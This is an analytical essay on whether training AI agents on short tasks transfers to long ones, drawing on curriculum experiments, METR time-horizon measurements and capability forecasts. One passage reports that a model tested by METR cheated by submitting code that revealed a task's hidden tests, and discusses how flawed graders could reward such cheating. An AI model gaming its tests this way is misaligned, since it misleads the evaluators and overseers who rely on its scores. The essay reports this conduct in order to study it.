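Long training works better when short training comes first. Dang and colleagues trained their 8K model further at 16K on the rollouts that were long enough, and it then made 123 successful attempts, compared with 110 for the model trained at 16K from the start. The benefit seems to come mainly from the order of training, not from the two extra passes through the long rollouts that the further training included. When they used only half of those rollouts, the model still made 122 successful attempts, and the two stages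 together took 39 hours instead of 51. They had chosen the half that the 8K model predicted best, but a random half led to 121 successes.

Training on long tasks didn't noticeably damage short-task skill in *h1* either. After the full curriculum, the model was almost as good at single problems as it was after training only on single problems. This makes sense because working through a chain of arithmetic problems also gives the model practice at single problems.

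Training the web agents with the rising limit raised success on a recipe site from 26% to 57%, but lowered it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from 55% to 45%. A fixed limit of 10 raised success on GitHub to 71%. The agent trained with the rising limit often left GitHub to search with Bing when it could have used the site's own filters. Long attempts taught it to explore, and it explored even when it knew a direct route. Training on long attempts seems most likely to interfere with short tasks when it rewards a habit that those tasks don't need.

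Short tasks can also replace some long ones in the training data. Motwani and colleagues ran a curriculum with 100 examples at each length from one to four problems, then cut the four-problem chains to 50 or 25 and added shorter ones to keep the total the same. With fewer long chains, the models solved 15.0% to 16.1% of four-problem chains, compared with 16.6% for the even mixture, but training used 24% to 32% more tokens. A laboratory would probably accept that trade for database migrations, because a two-week training task costs far more to build and check than a one-hour one.

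## What measured time horizons show and what forecasts assume

Successful training should lengthen time horizons, whether a laboratory relies on transfer from short tasks or trains on long ones directly. METR has measured very fast growth in time horizons on software tasks. The first five rows of the table below come from results METR published in January 2026, when it introduced a larger set of tasks.

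| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range |

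The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, though neither model had changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The old procedure penalised steep curves, so it favoured shallower ones, which cross 50% at longer task lengths for strong models. The Opus 4.6 figure includes this correction, but the rows above it don't.

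Kwa and colleagues originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, 7-fold if they double every 131 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. With the old tasks, the estimates for the same two periods were 165 and 109 days, so how much growth has recently sped up depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

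The growth rate is still more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

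An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, since long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

### Running out of long tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the others.

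A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning problems that mostly involve optimisation. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. But a model that becomes very good at one kind of long task will appear to have improved at long tasks in general.

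Cheating makes time horizons even harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some attempts, the model submitted code that revealed a task's hidden tests. The model's estimated horizon depends on how METR treats attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
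|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | not meaningful |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

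The cheating may also reflect how models are trained. An outcome reward is the same for honest work and for a cheat that the grader misses, so a model trained with flawed graders could learn to look for flaws. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Later METR evaluations have used other tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

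### Why the trend can't establish length transfer

Suppose two laboratories each release a model with a 16-hour horizon. One trained its model only on tasks of up to an hour, and the other used tasks of up to 20 hours. The first model would be strong evidence that training on short tasks carries over to longer ones, and the second would be no evidence of it, but METR's chart would show both at the same height.

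Laboratories don't disclose how long their training tasks are, and even an outside investigator with a lot of access may be unable to share what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The assessment covered how much AI speeds up research rather than the length of training tasks, but a laboratory would have the same reason to keep those lengths secret.

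Laboratories can probably afford some long tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), calculates that a billion dollars would buy a million training environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He prices an hour of a decent software engineer's time at about $100, so a $10,000 environment could take 100 hours to build. He considers a billion dollars a plausible budget, since the larger laboratories were already spending many times that in 2025. Part of the growth in horizons therefore quite possibly came from training on longer tasks.

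METR's tasks also resemble those that laboratories use for training. METR points out that any task a program can grade can serve as an RL environment. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would need to build more realistic environments than the laboratories do, which is hard.

As training changed, developers also improved pre-training, used more computation for RL and built better harnesses. The harness used in the test seems to be the least important of these. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for other reasons but notes that METR tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no difference. When METR moved its tests to different software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, which are small changes compared with the confidence intervals. But these tests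 only change the harness around a finished model, so they don't show how much the model gained from being trained in a good one.

AI itself may be another cause. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it by October 2026 to AI assistance. If Anthropic's researchers use AI to find better training methods, horizons could grow faster even if transfer from short tasks didn't change.

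The trend in measured time horizons counts against a very pessimistic view. Some combination of transfer and direct training has produced models that can finish many self-contained software tasks that take a person a working day or more, though we can't tell from the trend how much of this ability came from transfer.

### Agents on real research work

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them and a program can score them. Most jobs require more background knowledge, come with less precise instructions and involve other people. OpenAI has published figures on its agents' success at its own research tasks, which are closer to ordinary work.

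In the September 2026 figures, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
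|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the task length at which they succeeded about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. However, researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and their choices may have changed as the agents improved.

Success also fell less with length than Ord's half-life model predicts. In that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to 21% rather than 35%. Variation in difficulty between tasks of the same length could explain the difference, as it could in METR's data.

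The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring can take hours but require few decisions, so the time a person spends on it may overstate how many dependent steps the task involves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

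The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He read the company's chart of real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). After the November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

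Naam compares these figures with METR-style horizons inferred from a general index of AI capabilities, and finds that the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. In Kwa and colleagues' test, outsiders were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. If outsiders would be slower than OpenAI's own researchers by the same factor, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 2 to 7 times. Naam puts this difference in speed at up to tenfold.

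The rest of the gap probably comes more from the kind of work than from its length. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. Time horizons also vary by field, and METR found that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. With a gap of that size, a model with a time horizon of one work-month on software tasks would have a horizon of only about two to four hours on visual computer use.

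The slow growth Naam reports and the fast growth OpenAI reports are compatible because they describe different parts of the success curve. Agents can learn to finish many more four-hour tasks while still failing one in five 16-minute tasks. Naam's figure is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over a project without checking it, while OpenAI's rising success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether agents can do longer tasks at all.

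### Length in older forecasts

Forecasters had to make assumptions about the length of training tasks well before useful agents existed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One of her inputs was the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model must process before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This might be about a second of experience for next-token prediction, or an entire project if the model gets a single score at the end.

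In simplified form, her estimate was

training computation = computation per second of experience × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples.

An 80-hour database migration takes 288,000 seconds. If a model were scored only on the finished migration and needed the same number of samples, training it would take 288,000 times as much compute as training with a one-second horizon. If skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones, a laboratory could avoid this increase by training on short tasks. A forecaster who expects strong transfer can therefore use a short effective horizon, even for an AI system that will work for months.

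Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman tested part of this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), the source of the handwritten-digit experiment mentioned earlier. The linear rise they found supports Cotra's multiplication once the horizon is long enough for the linear part to outweigh the fixed number of samples needed at any length. But they trained a separate model at each horizon, so they measured how many samples direct training needs, not how well training on short tasks transfers to long ones.

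### Forecasting from the trend

More recent forecasts often start from METR's time horizons instead of the cost of training. Kwa and colleagues' original trend implied a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about March 2028, even at the old doubling time of seven months.

Cotra also underestimated recent progress. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast already looked much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

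Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. It says that if the trend holds, then sometime in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks.

These extrapolations leave out how models will learn to do longer tasks. Greenblatt gives the best defence of this omission. In 2025, some people expected a sudden jump once laboratories replaced their crude RL environments with good ones. He replied that better environments had already driven much of the recent progress, so the trend included their effect. A long trend of steady growth is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and the trend would slow without new ones.

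He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: training deep networks at large scale, and possibly generative pre-training. He thought RL and reasoning models had probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025, but he didn't count them among those advances. He expected roughly steady progress, and predicted that in about three years, around 2028, models would be able to complete half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check.

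His argument is strong against a forecast of a sudden jump. It gives less reason to expect the trend to continue, because the past trend comes from a period when laboratories moved from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting hours. If transfer is weak, they will have to train on tasks lasting weeks and then months, and the past trend doesn't show how many resources that will require. Greenblatt acknowledges that steady progress has depended on exponentially growing effort and that advances could run out.

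### Whether doublings get easier or harder

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, includes a parameter in its forecast for how the difficulty of each doubling of the time horizon changes. METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what its value should be.

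One reason to expect later doublings to be easier is that an AI system that could do everything a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, at least by comparison with people. Horizons can't reach infinity at a constant doubling time, so at some point the doublings would have to speed up. Another is that a model that can already plan a two-week project, keep useful notes and notice old mistakes may need few new skills for a four-week one. And if models learned from their work as people do, practice during a project could replace much of the training beforehand.

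Reinforcement learning gets harder as tasks get longer. If transfer is limited, a laboratory has to lengthen its training tasks as fast as it wants time horizons to grow, and longer tasks mean longer rollouts. Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 as the boost from growing computation weakens, which would make time horizons take longer to double even if skills carried over well.

Early evidence seemed to contradict the accelerating version of the AI Futures Project's forecast. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), β-redex noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, while the project's accelerating curve showed about 4 hours by the end of 2025. The curve was far too high for that date, since Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in METR's March 2026 tests, which made the forecast look much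 less far off. Naam's comparison is much less favourable to the forecast, because he uses real research tasks and finds a gap of more than 100 times.

By November 2026, METR's findings at Anthropic had led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought some people were overreacting. Unlike the project, he put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. METR's findings are about AI speeding up research, which could shorten the doubling time of time horizons however training works, so the shorter timelines don't show that these forecasters have become more confident in transfer from short tasks.

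### From 16 hours to a month or a year

A simple illustration shows how much the change in doubling times matters. Suppose the longest 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. Let *r* be the length of each doubling relative to the one before. Reaching a horizon of *H* hours takes *n* = log₂(*H*/16) doublings, and the time needed in months is

*T* = 4 × (*r*ⁿ − 1) / (*r* − 1),

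or simply 4*n* if every doubling takes the same time. A working month of 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about 7.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 17 months (August 2027) | 51 months (June 2030) |
| The same time | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 10% less than the last | 12 months (March 2027) | 21 months (December 2027) |

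The three cases reach a work-month within about five months of each other, but their dates for a work-year are two and a half years apart. Knowing exactly when models reach a work-month would therefore not help much in predicting when they reach a work-year, unless we also knew how the doubling time was changing. The case in which doublings get shorter eventually becomes absurd, because all the remaining doublings take only 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029.

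The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in March 2026 was either 8 or 32 hours, the constant-rate dates would move by only four months. But Naam's comparison with OpenAI suggests that, for the 80% horizon, real work is 33 times harder than METR-style tasks. If the same gap applied at 50%, models would need about five more doublings to do a work-month of real work. That would add 20 months at a constant rate, 56 months if doubling times lengthen, and less than 12 if they shorten.

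Ord's view of RL suggests that time horizons will take longer to double, since he expects little to carry over from short tasks and long tasks to provide little information for the compute they use. If varied tasks teach general persistence, doubling times are more likely to stay constant or shorten, because a model that has learned to plan and recover from mistakes can reuse those skills on longer tasks. Zhang and Khattab's view also suggests shorter doubling times if a harness can keep every step familiar to the model, but not if longer projects keep introducing new kinds of step.

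However, time horizons can keep doubling at a constant rate without strong transfer. Suppose a model can handle tasks three times as long as the longest ones it trained on, about the highest ratio tested in the RL experiments that controlled task length. It would need training tasks of about 56 hours to reach a work-month and about 670 hours to reach a work-year. If it could only handle tasks one and a half times as long, it would need training tasks of about 110 hours for a work-month and 1,330 hours for a work-year.

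A laboratory might well manage the 56-hour tasks with a curriculum and enough money. The 670-hour tasks are much harder to fit into the schedule because, at Ord's token counts and 100 tokens a second, one attempt would take more than seven weeks, nearly half the time allowed for a doubling. Faster models would help, as would agents that divide the work and run in parallel. But to keep the doubling time at four months, a laboratory would probably need either much cheaper attempts or more transfer from short tasks to long ones than these experiments have found.
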